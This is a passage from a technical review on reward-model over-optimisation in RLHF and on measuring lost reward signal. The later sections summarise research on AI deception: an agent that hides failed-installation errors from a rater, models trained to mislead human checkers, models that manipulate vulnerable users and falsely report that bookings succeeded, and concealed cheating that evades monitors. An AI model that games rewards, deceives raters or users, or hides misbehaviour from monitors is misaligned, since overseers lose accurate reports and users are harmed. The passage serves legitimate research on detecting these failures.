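The KL at the peak is also not an estimate of Fathi's witness capacity. The peak is where further optimisation stops improving the average response, while the theoretical threshold is where good and bad responses become indistinguishable. The example with independent noise has no peak at any KL, and in the summariser example the signal disappears while the gold reward does not change.

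A more direct experiment checks how well the proxy ranks the policy's own responses as training proceeds. *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) does this every 50 steps, using a gold model's ranking as the correct one.

### Over-optimisation without a separate reward model

DPO, or direct preference optimization, trains a policy directly on human comparisons. It starts from the formula for the optimal policy and solves it for the reward:

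r(y) = β ln(π(y)/π_ref(y)) + β ln Z.

The term with Z is the same for every response to a prompt, so it cancels when two responses are compared. The Bradley–Terry formula for people's choices then contains only the policy and the reference policy. Training adjusts the policy to make the recorded choices as probable as possible, and the policy acts as its own reward model. Two related methods, IPO and SLiC, use the same difference between responses with other loss functions. IPO trains toward a fixed margin between the preferred response and the other one, while SLiC stops widening the margin once it is large enough.

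*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues, 2024) tested whether these methods over-optimise too. The researchers trained Pythia language models of 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters to summarise Reddit posts, using all three methods and seven values of β. GPT-4 judged how often each model's summaries beat those in the dataset. As the KL budget grew, the win rate rose and then fell for all three methods. Runs with a wide budget did best after a quarter of the training data, then got worse. The smallest model moved furthest from its reference policy and over-optimised almost immediately. The largest over-optimised less, and with IPO its win rate showed little or no decline.

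Gao and colleagues' formula for reinforcement learning fitted these results well with the win rate in place of the gold reward, and its error was half that of a quadratic in KL. A quadratic in d, the formula for best-of-n, fitted about as well, so the data confirm that the win rate rises and then falls but don't determine the exact shape of the curve.

Length was part of the problem, and the smaller models favoured long summaries more consistently than the larger ones. But correcting for length did not prevent the decline, and Rafailov and colleagues thought it might worsen it. Among models of the same size, a model's win rate also could not be predicted from how accurately its implicit reward predicted human choices.

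In the training that produced these humps, the policy cannot obscure the evidence it learns from, because the comparisons exist before training begins, the policy adds nothing to them, and no reward model scores its new responses. The policy's quality still rises and falls much as it does under RLHF, so a hump-shaped curve is not a sign of obfuscation.

Rafailov and colleagues attribute the decline to the fact that different policies can fit the same comparisons equally well. Suppose a prompt has three possible responses, and the data contain one vote for the first over the second and one for the second over the first. The loss is lowest when the policy treats the first two alike. A policy that writes each of them half the time reaches this minimum, but so does one that always writes the third response, which does not appear in the data. In a small simulated task, all three methods shifted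 substantial probability to sequences missing from the data.

### Apologies, legal jargon and a judge's vocabulary

Huang, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics*, describe a reward model that had accidentally learned to give high scores to responses containing apologies. During reinforcement learning the policy apologised persistently, its rewards became inflated, and training collapsed. This single case illustrates the mechanism but doesn't show how often it occurs.

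The policy clearly exploited an error in the reward model. Whether it also obscured anything depends on which responses contained apologies beforehand. If good and bad responses apologised equally often, adding an apology to all of them, like the summariser's stock opening, would raise every score without changing the ranking. But if apologies had mostly accompanied honest admissions that the model could not help, adding them everywhere would have erased a useful cue.

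Huang and colleagues also found that, late in training, their reward model often gave nearly identical scores to different responses to the same prompt. GRPO and RLOO, the algorithms they used, reward each response for scoring above the others in its group, so identical scores give the policy almost nothing to learn from. The researchers attribute the similar scores to responses becoming more alike. This would be harmless if the responses were equally good, but otherwise the reward model would be failing to distinguish better responses from worse ones.

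Huang and colleagues compared the policy's hidden states, the internal activations it computes while processing text, for groups of eight over-optimised and eight normal responses. The average similarity was 0.67 among the over-optimised responses and 0.75 among the normal ones, but only 0.45 between over-optimised and normal responses. An observer with access to the hidden states might therefore have recognised responses that the reward model overrated. Hidden states also reflect differences in wording, so some of this contrast may also have been visible in the text.

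*Better Call Reward* (2026) studied models trained for legal reasoning. After training with GRPO, accuracy on 320 held-out examples fell by 43 percentage points. The model got 141 examples wrong that it had previously got right, and corrected only 4 earlier mistakes. Its answers grew by 86 words on average and contained more citations and more legal jargon.

The study also tracked the correlation between the proxy reward and the true reward over about 15,000 responses during training. The correlation stayed near zero and was often negative. It is a more direct measure than a gap between averages of how well the proxy separated correct answers from incorrect ones, and it suggests that the policy had little signal to erase. The proxy hardly rewarded correct answers, so the policy could drift towards answers that merely sounded like a lawyer's.

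The KL values logged in the study are probably averages per token rather than totals for whole responses. Between steps 15 and 45, accuracy on a smaller test set fell from 50% to 33%, while the logged KL rose from about 0.001 to 0.007. If those values covered whole responses, the inequality behind Wahi's bound would allow accuracy to change by about eight points at most. Chance may account for some of the 17-point fall, since the test set had only 84 examples. If the values are per token, 0.007 nats adds up to about 2 nats over 300 tokens.

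Exploitation doesn't require training the policy's weights. Wahi reports that, in one case, revising a system's prompt raised the share of its explanations that a judge model approved from 23.1% to 80.0%. The new prompt had led the system to use vocabulary that the judge tended to approve. The system's precision at its actual task, identifying defects, did not change. If sound explanations had used this vocabulary more often than unsound ones before the revision, the judge also lost a way of telling them apart.

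### Success and failure rising together

Luo and colleagues trained robots to open a drawer, and the robots improved at the task while a particular error became more common. A gold reward that counted only successes would have shown steady improvement and no over-optimisation.

Before training, the policy opened the requested middle drawer in 17.2% of 512 simulated attempts and wrongly opened the upper one in 14.1%. The researchers trained it in five separate runs on scores from the reward model Robometer, each with 40 rounds of 126 attempts. Successes and wrong-drawer failures increased in every run, by averages of 10.2 and 10.9 percentage points. Training with a second reward model, RoboReward-8B, also increased both, successes by 5.9 points and wrong-drawer failures by 11.6.

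The error carried over to a physical robot arm. In 120 attempts, the untrained policy opened the wrong drawer 8.3% of the time. That rate was 24.2% for policies trained on Robometer's scores and 10.0% for policies trained on the simulator's record of task completion. The success rate rose from 10.8% for the untrained policy to 17.5% with Robometer and 20.0% with the simulator's record.

Luo and colleagues traced the new failures by repeating the same simulated situations before and after training. In runs from a second starting policy, of the attempts that had failed in other ways before training, 302 became successes and 189 became wrong-drawer failures. The formula for the optimal policy predicts this pattern.

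The reward model's error was already visible in the starting policy's attempts. Predictions based on those attempts, like the cube-stacking ones above, were right in all nine main studies. The researchers made seven of the predictions before training.

In the drawer runs above, training on a learned reward raised both success and the error. When Luo and colleagues optimised much harder, success fell in both runs, as is typical of over-optimisation. These runs used a restricted policy that generated its movements by choosing among 24 fixed patterns of random noise. GRPO training concentrated on the patterns with the highest Robometer scores, and wrong-drawer failures came to dominate.

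The drawer experiment also suggests that a score can lose signal without any failure becoming better disguised, because the policy makes fewer of the mistakes that the reward model can recognise. Before training, Robometer's accuracy was 85% against all failures and 54% against wrong-drawer failures, which implies about 91% against the rest. Wrong-drawer attempts made up 17% of failures before training and 34% afterwards. If Robometer's accuracy on each kind of failure stayed the same, this change in the mix would lower its overall accuracy from 85% to about 78%. That drop would be a mild case of obfuscation by the strict definition, although it is calculated rather than measured.

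The overall figure can also be high even when the reward model usually scores one kind of failure above success. Luo and colleagues pooled the attempts of the second starting policy with those of the policies trained from it. Robometer scored successes above failures 81% of the time overall, but above wrong-drawer failures only 37% of the time.

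## Estimating lost signal from a training run

To measure how well a reward model's scores separate good responses from bad ones, a developer needs scores and quality labels for the policy's own responses at several points in training. Average rewards don't measure this. Casper and colleagues note that over-optimisation is hard to detect during training without labelled examples of the kinds of responses the policy is exploring.

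### A measurement at each checkpoint

Developers save copies of the policy, called checkpoints, during training. At each checkpoint, starting with the reference policy, they could sample several responses to each of a fixed set of prompts and score them with the reward model. They would also label each response good or bad using a trusted measure that doesn't use the reward model's score. This measure could be an answer key for a maths problem, or a person who checks every claim in a summary against the original post.

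Each checkpoint then has two score distributions, p for good responses and q for bad ones. The Chernoff information C between them measures the remaining signal, and the drop in C from its value at the reference policy measures the lost signal. Plotting the lost signal against the policy's KL divergence from the reference policy shows how the two are related. The starting value of C corresponds to Fathi's witness capacity, and the KL divergence is a proxy for obfuscation capacity.

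The two distributions should also be plotted separately, to distinguish one-sided imitation from other changes in the scores.

Scores have to be compared within prompts, because a reward model learns from pairs of responses to the same prompt, and this training doesn't fix the level of scores from one prompt to the next. The simplest statistic, A, is the share of same-prompt pairs of one good and one bad response in which the good response scores higher, counting a tie as half. Many papers report a version of A that pools all prompts, called AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve).

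### From accuracy to nats

If both distributions are normal with equal variance, A determines C. Let the means be d standard deviations apart. The difference between a random good score and a random bad one is then normal, with mean d and standard deviation √2, so A is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below d/√2. If z is the normal quantile of A, then d = √2 z. Substituting this into the earlier formulas, d²/8 for the Chernoff information and d²/2 for one-sided imitation, gives

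C = z²/4

one-sided imitation = z².

| Good response scores higher (A) | Signal (C), nats | Imitation, KL on bad responses | Imitation, KL for whole policy if half its responses are bad |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 0.02 | 0.06 | 0.03 |
| 75% | 0.11 | 0.45 | 0.23 |
| 90% | 0.41 | 1.64 | 0.82 |
| 95% | 0.68 | 2.71 | 1.35 |
| 99% | 1.35 | 5.41 | 2.71 |

Partial imitation requires much less divergence. Raising the bad scores until the quantile falls from z to z′ requires (z − z′)² nats on the bad responses. Lowering A from 90% to 75% therefore requires 0.37 nats, or 0.18 for the whole policy if half its responses are bad. This removes 72% of the signal with slightly less divergence than best-of-two sampling.

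The conversion is rough when scores are not normally distributed. In the summary example, A is 80%, which converts to 0.18 nats, while the exact value is 0.223. The error is larger in the example where half of good answers and 1% of bad ones contain a supporting citation. There, A is 74.5%, which converts to 0.11 nats of signal and 0.43 of imitation, while the exact values are 0.27 and 1.61. With a few thousand labelled responses, a developer can avoid assuming normality by sorting scores into bins and computing the Chernoff information from its definition.

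Small samples make C very uncertain. With 200 good and 200 bad responses, an estimated A of 75% has a margin of error of about five points, so C could be anywhere from 0.07 to 0.18 nats. C is also the same whether A is 75% or 25%, even though the reward model favours bad responses at 25%, so the plot should show A as well as C.

### The budget compared with the signal

These formulas allow a rough comparison between the signal and the KL budget, calculated from assumed values of A rather than measured from a training run.

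Best-of-16 has a KL divergence of 1.84 nats, which is about 16 times the signal when A is 75% and 4.5 times when A is 90%. It exceeds the 1.64 nats that one-sided imitation requires at 90%. A reward model would need an A above 99.6% to have a signal of more than 1.84 nats. *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation Through the Lens of Reward Overoptimization* (Kim, Kang and colleagues, 2025) used best-of-1,024, at about 5.93 nats, which is more than imitation requires even when A is 99%. Best-of-n is only a unit of distance here, since it selects responses and cannot reword a bad one.

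The comparison is less exact for reinforcement learning, because papers often report the penalty coefficient β but not the resulting divergence. The legal-reasoning run described earlier had moved about 2 nats by step 45, if its logged values are averages per token. Gao and colleagues found that reinforcement learning needed far more KL than best-of-n for the same gain in gold reward. A weak penalty allows a large divergence. For example, the PPO runs in *RewardBench 2* (2025), a benchmark for reward models, used a β of 0.05. If scores were normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1, the optimal policy at that β would be 200 nats from its reference policy, though real runs stop long before reaching the optimum.

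The KL budget therefore usually exceeds the signal, so the limit permits obfuscation but does not show that it occurs. The comparison assumes normal scores with equal variance and a constant share of good responses. It also assumes that all of the policy's KL can go toward raising the scores of bad responses, which heavily favours obfuscation. In a real run, some KL also comes from better answers and from wording changes that don't affect the score, and the policy may not be able to distinguish its bad responses from its good ones.

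A low enough KL can still rule out complete removal of the signal. If a constant share w of responses is good, the earlier threshold −ln Σ p^w q^(1−w) becomes w(1−w)z² for normal scores. With an A of 90% and w = 0.9, the threshold is 0.15 nats. Best-of-two sampling has a higher KL than that, so the guarantee will seldom help.

### Accuracy on the policy's own responses

A reward model can lose accuracy as the policy trains, even if the policy gets no better at disguising bad responses. *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) explains this as a statistical problem. A reward model that cannot represent human preferences exactly learns the best approximation for the responses it was trained on, which come from the initial policy. Once the policy produces different responses, another approximation would fit better, and training the reward model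 on more data from the initial policy would not produce it.

*D2PO* (2024) measured the decline on small models by comparing a reward model's rankings with a gold reward throughout training. The reward model, trained on 50,000 comparisons and then kept fixed, ranked pairs of responses from the current policy, which then trained on those rankings. Accuracy fell in most of the tasks, most sharply in arithmetic and in a game of collecting words, and was near 50% at some points. An A of 50% means the ranking is unusable. But accuracy may also have fallen because the pairs became closer in quality, as may have happened with Stiennon and colleagues' summaries.

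Answer keys remove that ambiguity. *Calibrated Decision Rewards* (Agnihotri and Kapoor, 2026) used a 26-billion-parameter reward model to estimate the probability that a maths answer was correct without seeing the reference answer. These estimates served as the reward for training a 1.7-billion-parameter Qwen3 policy for 100 steps, and all 25,600 of the policy's samples were also checked against the answer key. The policy's accuracy on a standard test rose from 72.2% to 76.8%, about the same as after training on the answer key itself (76.9%). A random reward raised accuracy by 0.65 points, which was within the margin of error. The average reward stayed four to six percentage points below true accuracy throughout training, so scores did not inflate.

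Over the whole run, the reward model's AUROC was 0.956, which converts to 0.73 nats. This overstates the signal within each problem, because the pooled AUROC also reflects how well the reward model separates easy problems from hard ones. When exactly one of a problem's eight sampled answers was right, the reward model ranked it first 59.3% of the time. If scores were normally distributed, an AUROC of 0.956 would give about 82%. The observed 59.3% corresponds to an AUROC of roughly 0.87 and a signal of 0.33 nats, less than half the pooled estimate.

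The researchers also trained a policy for 50 steps on problems that the starting model usually failed. The reward model was overconfident on these problems, giving answers an average probability of 0.28 of being correct when only 17% were, and its AUROC was 0.89. But the share of wrong answers it judged correct stayed at 9–10% throughout. One-sided imitation would have raised that share, so this is fairly direct evidence that none occurred. The evidence comes from a single short run by a company testing its own reward model, with a policy about a fifteenth of that model's size.

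Another check takes less work because it needs no quality labels. In *Information-Theoretic Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF*, Miao, Ding and colleagues (2025) found that responses GPT-4 identified as reward hacking lay far from the initial model's responses in the reward model's internal representation. They proposed tracking the share of responses that are statistical outliers in that representation. This can catch new exploits that produce unusual responses, but it would miss bad responses that successfully imitate ordinary good ones.

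### Benchmarks and the results of training

Developers usually judge a reward model by its accuracy on a fixed benchmark. A benchmark score cannot measure lost signal, because the benchmark's responses stay the same as training changes the policy's responses. The score could still be useful if it predicted the outcome of training.

A reward model's benchmark score predicts best-of-n results fairly well. *RewardBench 2* tests whether a reward model can pick the one correct response out of four, and across 113 reward models the scores had a correlation of 0.87 with best-of-16 results. The scores were much less predictive of PPO results, which were measured with 17 reward models. Reward models with very low scores produced poor policies, but those scoring from 49.8 to 68.5 produced about equally good ones. Some of the highest-scoring reward models barely improved the policy when they had been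 built from a different base model than the policy.

Wen, Lou and colleagues (2024), in *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation*, found similar results in a more controlled experiment. They trained ten reward models on data with different shares of flipped labels, then treated each in turn as the gold standard for the other nine. They measured the share of the possible gain in gold score that each policy achieved. The rank correlation between this share and reward model accuracy was 0.75 for best-of-n and 0.61 for PPO. Reward models of similar accuracy could produce quite different policies. They also derived how accuracy should relate to over-optimisation if scores and errors were normally distributed, but their reward models did not follow this prediction. The Gaussian conversion above relies on a similar assumption, so it may also be inaccurate.

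How well a reward model's accuracy predicts over-optimisation depends heavily on the test responses. Kim and colleagues measured how far the proxy and gold curves diverged for 14 reward models on maths problems. Accuracy on an existing benchmark, which pairs correct solutions written by people with wrong ones written by GPT-4, explained only 1–3% of the variation in over-optimisation. The human solutions were much shorter, so a reward model could tell them apart by length. Accuracy on sets of three correct and three incorrect solutions from assorted models explained 84–94%. *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF* (Frick, Li and colleagues, 2025) likewise presents a benchmark built to predict the results of training, so the weak predictions of older benchmarks are partly a fault of their design.

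Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025) argue in *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* that accuracy should be measured on the training prompts and the current policy's responses. Wen and colleagues took their test responses from the model they were about to train and found no consistent benefit, with a correlation of 0.64 for best-of-n and 0.65 for PPO. This result does not show whether responses from checkpoints later in training would be more informative.

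Accuracy also ignores how far apart the scores are. Razin and colleagues proved that a policy can learn arbitrarily slowly from a reward model with perfect accuracy if the model gives nearly equal scores to the responses the policy is likely to write. Chernoff information ignores the size of the gap too. Dividing every score by a thousand leaves both A and C unchanged, but makes the reward tiny compared with the KL penalty. An estimate of lost signal should therefore include the average gap between good and bad scores.

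### Reward models trained on swapped labels

In *Aligning to Illusions*, Wu (2026) deliberately damaged the reward signal by a known amount, so the experiment tests the tools for measuring lost signal. Wu swapped the preferred and rejected responses in up to half of 160,800 training comparisons, then trained reward models with 86 million and 2 billion parameters. The damage occurred before any policy was trained, so it was not obfuscation.

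Swapping 10% of the labels lowered the smaller model's accuracy by only 0.9 percentage points, but it reversed the model's preference on 11% of test pairs. The average score gap between preferred and rejected responses fell much faster than accuracy, halving when 16% of labels were swapped for the smaller model and 33% for the larger one.

A smaller reward gap need not mean a worse ranking, though Wu describes this as a halving of the reward signal. Suppose people prefer A to B 88% of the time, which is a lead of two points under the Bradley–Terry formula. If 16.3% of labels are then swapped at random, A wins 76% of the recorded comparisons. A perfectly trained reward model still ranks A first, but its lead falls by nearly half, to 1.13 points. Random swaps weaken the reward relative to the KL penalty before they do much harm to the ranking.

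Wu then used the damaged reward models to choose among 64 responses to each of 200 prompts, with the undamaged model as the gold standard. The gain from best-of-n shrank as more labels were swapped. With 50% swapped, there was no gain, but the proxy score of the chosen response still rose with every increase in n, so a rising proxy score is not evidence that a reward model has any signal. This extreme case would have been detectable from the reward model's accuracy, which had fallen to chance.

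The amount of signal lost depended more on which labels were wrong than on how many. Swapping the labels on the 30% of pairs with the largest score gaps left most of the signal intact, while swapping them on the 30% with the smallest gaps nearly destroyed it. Errors concentrated on pairs with small score gaps do not cancel out as random errors do.

### Failures hidden by the overall figure

Even an accurate estimate of A can conceal the failures that matter most. In the robot experiments by Luo and colleagues, an overall A of 85% hid one of only 54% for wrong-drawer failures, the kind that training made more common. The overall figure is a weighted average,

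A = λ × A(wrong drawer) + (1 − λ) × A(other failures),

where λ is the share of failures that involve the wrong drawer, which was 17% at the start. The reward model recognised most other failures easily because the robot had made little progress. Converted to nats, the overall signal is 0.27, but the signal against wrong-drawer failures is 0.002. Disguising those failures completely would take about 0.01 nats, which is hardly more than nothing.

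Luo and colleagues traced the error to how the reward model processed the instruction. When they changed the instruction to name the upper drawer, the model still gave higher scores to attempts that opened the middle one.

Computing A separately for each kind of failure shows where the signal is weak, but not which failures training will amplify. In one set of drawer experiments, the starting A for successes against wrong-drawer failures had a correlation of only 0.10 with the later change in wrong-drawer failures. The correlation was 0.80 for the average wrong-drawer score minus the average score over all attempts, which is the quantity that matters in the formula for the optimal policy.

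Breaking A down by kind of failure also helps explain why A falls during training. If A stays constant within each kind, the overall fall comes from a change in the mix of failures. If A falls within a kind, those failures have become harder for the reward model to recognise. The developer can separate the two effects by reweighting each checkpoint's failures to match the mix at the start of training.

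### Errors in the trusted measure

The estimate depends on accurate labels. Suppose half of a policy's summaries are unfaithful and have become as confident as the faithful ones, with 80% of each group unhedged. The true A is then 50%. If the person checking the summaries mislabels half of the confident unfaithful ones as faithful, the apparent A is about 60%. Part of the lost signal seems to have survived because a smaller share of the summaries labeled unfaithful are confident.

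Random labeling errors have the opposite effect. If the true A is 90%, half the responses are good, and 10% of labels are wrong at random, the measured A is 82% and the estimated signal falls from 0.41 to 0.21 nats. A constant error rate distorts the estimates at every checkpoint similarly, but if responses become harder to judge as training proceeds, the rising error rate will look like lost signal.

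Human labels can be unreliable. Wu asked 50 people to choose the better of two AI responses, and on some trials then showed them the rejected response as if they had chosen it. Participants noticed the swap in only 9% of 200 such trials, and many went on to justify the choice they hadn't made. This doesn't prove that their original choices were wrong, but those choices agreed with the dataset's existing labels only 56% of the time, so a single label per response would be a poor trusted measure for this kind of data.

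Most quality is also a matter of degree, unlike the correctness of a maths answer, so a good/bad label needs a cut-off. If training turns terrible summaries into mediocre ones that still fall below the cut-off, the good and bad groups become closer in quality and A falls, even though the reward model distinguishes quality as well as before. Comparing only pairs with a similar difference in trusted quality at every checkpoint reduces this problem, but requires graded labels.

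A completed run shows how much signal one optimiser removed from one starting point. Obfuscation capacity is the most that any policy within the budget could remove, so the run gives only a lower bound on it. Longer training, another algorithm or a more capable policy might remove more. To test this, a developer could train a policy to write responses that the trusted measure labels bad but the reward model scores highly. A larger loss of signal than in the first run would raise the lower bound, but failing to find one would not establish an upper bound.

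## When raters cannot see what matters, and when models learn to mislead them

Measuring lost signal requires someone who can tell good responses from bad ones. The raters whose choices train a reward model often can't, because they see only part of what the policy did. A chatbot that searches the web reads pages its users never open, and a coding agent may run hundreds of commands for each line it reports.

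### Rating work from a partial record

*When Your AIs Deceive You*, by Lang, Foote and colleagues, models a rater who sees only some observations of an agent's attempt at a task, such as a log file. From these the rater forms a belief about what happened and estimates the attempt's true value. The rater then compares two attempts by their estimated values, following the Bradley–Terry formula.

With unlimited comparisons, standard RLHF learns the rater's estimate instead of the true value. Write G for the true value of an attempt and G_obs for the estimate. Lang and colleagues define

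overestimation error = max(0, G_obs − G)

underestimation error = max(0, G − G_obs),

and average each over the attempts a policy makes. A policy shows *deceptive inflation*, relative to another policy, if its average overestimation error is larger and it looks better to the rater. It shows *overjustification* if its average underestimation error is smaller but its true value is lower, so that it has paid too much to make a good impression. Their example of overjustification is a PhD student who spends the whole weekly meeting explaining last week's work, which leaves no time to plan the next steps.

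Their main theorem compares a truly optimal policy that RLHF would not choose with a policy that RLHF would choose but that is not optimal. If the same events always produce the same observations, the policy chosen by RLHF must show deceptive inflation, overjustification or both. The reason is a piece of bookkeeping. For any policy, on average,

apparent value = true value + overestimation − underestimation.

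The policy chosen by RLHF has a higher apparent value than the optimal policy but a lower true value. The difference between apparent and true value equals overestimation minus underestimation, so the RLHF policy must have more overestimation than the optimal policy, less underestimation, or both. More overestimation meets the definition of deceptive inflation, and less underestimation meets the definition of overjustification.

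Neither definition requires intention. An agent that has no concept of a rater can satisfy both, because training reinforces whatever looks good in the log.

### Hiding a failed installation

The paper's main example is an agent that has to install graphics drivers and then CUDA, a package for running computations on graphics cards. The agent can skip CUDA, install it normally, or install it with the error messages suppressed. If CUDA doesn't appear in the log, the rater who reads it thinks the agent either hid the error from a failed installation or skipped CUDA. The rater's suspicion is the probability they assign to the first explanation.

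Suppose a working installation is worth 10 points, skipping it 0, a failure with a visible error −5, and a failure with a hidden error −6. These values are illustrative, but they reproduce the estimation errors that Lang and colleagues report. If the suspicion is 50%, a log without any mention of CUDA looks worth

0.5 × (−6) + 0.5 × 0 = −3.

The true value of a hidden failure is −6, so the rater overestimates it by 3 points. If half of all installations fail and the agent always suppresses errors, the rater overestimates by 1.5 points on average.

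| Action | True value, if CUDA installs 50% of the time | Apparent value at 50% suspicion | True value, if CUDA installs 10% of the time | Apparent value at 90% suspicion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skip CUDA | 0 | −3 | 0 | −5.4 |
| Install, errors shown | 2.5 | 2.5 | −3.5 | −3.5 |
| Install, errors hidden | 2 | 3.5 | −4.4 | −3.9 |

When CUDA installs successfully half the time and the rater's suspicion of an empty log is 50%, RLHF trains the agent to hide errors, although showing them is better. This behavior is called deceptive inflation. Hiding an error earns a better rating as long as the suspicion is below 5/6 (about 83%), because an empty log then looks better than a visible error.

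A more suspicious rater doesn't necessarily solve the problem. When CUDA installs only 10% of the time, the agent should skip it. But at 90% suspicion, an empty log looks like a concealed failure, so RLHF teaches the agent to attempt an installation that will probably fail, with the errors visible. In this case of overjustification, the agent gives up 3.5 points of true value to avoid being underestimated by 5.4.

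In another example, the agent installs NumPy, a Python library, and the default log shows nothing when the installation succeeds. A rater who is 90% sure that an empty log means success gives the agent nearly full credit for doing nothing, so RLHF teaches it to skip the installation. If the rater is only 10% sure, the agent installs NumPy but fills the log with detail that the rater would rather not read. Lang and colleagues trained simulated agents on both examples. The agents switched from one behaviour to the other exactly where the theory predicted in the CUDA example, and with four exceptions in the NumPy example.

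### No signal to remove

Skipping CUDA and hiding a failed installation leave the same log. The two distributions of evidence are therefore identical, and the Chernoff information C between them is zero. An actor can defeat every test if its distortion budget ε is at least C, so here the agent doesn't have to distort anything. The rater can't determine which of the two happened from any number of logs, and neither can a larger reward model trained on the same logs.

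The KL penalty still affects whether the agent learns to suppress errors. A visible error is easy to distinguish from an empty log, and the agent has to change its behaviour to replace one with the other. If the reference policy suppresses errors in 10% of its installations, suppressing them every time requires a KL divergence of −ln 0.1, or 2.3 nats. If it suppresses them in 1%, the divergence is 4.6 nats. In the table, hiding errors scores one point higher than showing them, so moving from 10% to 100% raises the average score by 0.9 and improves the RLHF objective for any β below 0.39. The penalty can therefore keep a policy from adopting behaviour that the rater cannot see, but it doesn't help the rater see that behaviour.

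In these examples, the rater's belief stays fixed while the policy changes. Lang and colleagues point out that a rater who knew the exact policy and reasoned perfectly would estimate its value correctly on average. Such a rater would know that an empty log means failure when the agent always suppresses errors. Real raters don't have this knowledge, and a reward model frozen before policy training can't be updated to reflect it.

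Developers could instead try to correct for what the rater doesn't see. Lang and colleagues tested this on four versions of the two examples, giving the learning algorithm the rater's exact beliefs. The algorithm found the optimal policy in three of them, while standard RLHF had found it in none. In the fourth, the CUDA example at 50% suspicion, the agent still hid errors. A successful installation leaves the same log whether or not the agent suppressed errors, so the comparisons determine only the average value of the two kinds of success, weighted by the rater's belief. A learner can assign a very high value to success with suppressed errors, lower the value of ordinary success to compensate, and still fit every comparison. Lang and colleagues call this freedom the *ambiguity*, and attribute one of the three successes to luck because that case had the ambiguity too.

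DPO has the same problem, because the comparisons it trains on already contain the raters' mistakes.

### People who accepted more wrong answers

Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, tested whether RLHF makes a model's errors harder for people to catch. They trained language models to write programs and to answer questions about long stories, arguing for each answer. People then had three to ten minutes to decide whether an output was correct.

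After training, the models were better at convincing people but no better at the tasks. The share of wrong outputs that people accepted as correct rose by 24.1 percentage points on the stories and 18.3 on the programs. This result is close to what one-sided imitation predicts, because the measure covers only wrong outputs and so better answers can't explain the rise. The models may have learned to disguise their errors or stopped making the kinds that people notice.

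Aaryan Chandna, Lukas Fluri and Micah Carroll meant to build on this work but found problems in its code, which they describe in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, a post on ICLR's blog track. On the story task, the reward model read the question, the two possible answers and the policy's argument, but not the story. The policy read only the story's opening, which in 86–88% of cases, according to GPT-4o, was not enough to settle the question. When Chandna and colleagues reran the original code, the trained policies chose the same answer letter about 98% of the time, whatever the question.

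The programming task had milder flaws. The code cut short about a third of the problem descriptions and limited each program to 384 tokens. Chandna and colleagues suspect that the token limit favoured dense programs, which are harder for people to check.

The researchers corrected one experiment, the story task with a general reward model trained on people's preferences between chatbot answers. They gave both the policy and the reward model the whole story, which required replacing Llama 2 with the newer Llama 3.1. They also had the policy reason before answering. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72% during training, whereas in the original experiment it fell from about 52% to about 50%. The proxy reward also rose, so the policy earned its higher scores at least partly by answering correctly.

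In another run, the researchers kept the new model and prompts but again removed most of the story. Accuracy stayed close to chance, but it no longer fell as the proxy reward rose. The missing text therefore explains why the policy could not learn to answer correctly, but it doesn't fully explain the original decline. The change of model or prompts must also have mattered, even though the post's summary attributes the reward hacking "entirely" to missing information.

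Chandna and colleagues' re-examination also did not test the main finding about people, because they did not repeat the human study. Nor did they rerun the programming task or the story task with a reward model trained specifically for it. They argue that a policy would have to fool the reward model before it learned to fool people, which is plausible but indirect.

Wen, Zhong and colleagues replied that they deliberately limited the reward model's information. People with little time can't check a long document for every answer, they argued, so a reward model without the story stands in for a realistic rater. They added that cutting text short is common in open-source training software, and that they had never prompted the models to deceive people or explicitly rewarded them for it. Chandna and colleagues object that the original paper doesn't mention these choices. The judges in the earlier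 experiments that paper drew on also lacked the full story, but they had other help, including a tool that checked quotations.

The two groups disagree about whether the set-up was realistic, but they agree that the reward model had almost no evidence of which answer was right. Training could therefore select only for how convincing the argument sounded, which makes the story experiment a practical case of the problem that Lang and colleagues analysed. The experiment is weak evidence about RLHF with a reward model that can read the source. The one corrected run suggests that training can improve accuracy a great deal in that case. The researchers did not need to assume in either version that the policy had any knowledge of who would judge it.

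### Pleasing users who are easy to mislead

Chandna and colleagues accept that optimising for approval creates an incentive to mislead, and say this incentive has already caused trouble in commercial systems trained on users' reactions. Carroll had earlier studied this kind of training with Williams and other colleagues in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (ICLR 2025). They trained language models on ratings from simulated users in settings such as therapy-style conversations and travel booking. The models reliably learned to manipulate or deceive users when this earned better ratings. For example, a model might tell a user that a booking had succeeded when it had failed.

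The user in that example, like the rater who reads the CUDA log, cannot see the failure when giving the rating, so the model gets credit for a success.

The models learned to manipulate users even when only 2% of the simulated users were vulnerable. They learned to recognise those users and behaved normally with everyone else. The average KL divergence of such a policy from the reference policy would be small. Suppose the reference policy would write a certain manipulative reply one time in a thousand. A policy that always writes it to the vulnerable 2%, and otherwise matches the reference policy, diverges by 6.9 nats in their conversations but by only 0.14 nats on average, which is less than best-of-two sampling does. A developer who checked a random sample of conversations would also find almost nothing wrong.

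Williams and colleagues tried mixing safety data into training and using another language model to filter out harmful replies. Both helped in some settings, but in others the models learned subtler manipulation.

These results show that training reinforces manipulative replies when they earn good ratings. The models did distinguish between kinds of users, but a policy can learn which cues predict a good rating for a given reply without representing the rating process. Where the models wrote out their reasoning, they often justified a harmful reply as being in the user's interest and didn't mention the rating. The users were simulated, and the researchers chose settings where manipulation would earn good ratings, so the experiments don't show how often it would do so with real users.

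### When a penalty favours concealment

A developer who notices bad behaviour can penalise it. *Fixed or just hidden?* (2026), a preprint from November, uses a simple model to show when this replaces open cheating with concealed cheating. An agent has a task that it does not expect to solve honestly, and success earns a reward of 1. Cheating costs k, and concealing it costs a further c. A monitor detects open cheating with probability d₀ and concealed cheating with probability d_K. If detected cheating forfeits the reward, the average payoffs are

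open cheating: 1 − d₀ − k

concealed cheating: 1 − d_K − c − k.

Concealed cheating gives the agent a higher payoff than open cheating when the punishment it avoids, d₀ − d_K, is greater than c, the payoff lost to concealment. If an honest attempt would give the agent nothing, concealed cheating is also better than honesty whenever its payoff is above zero.

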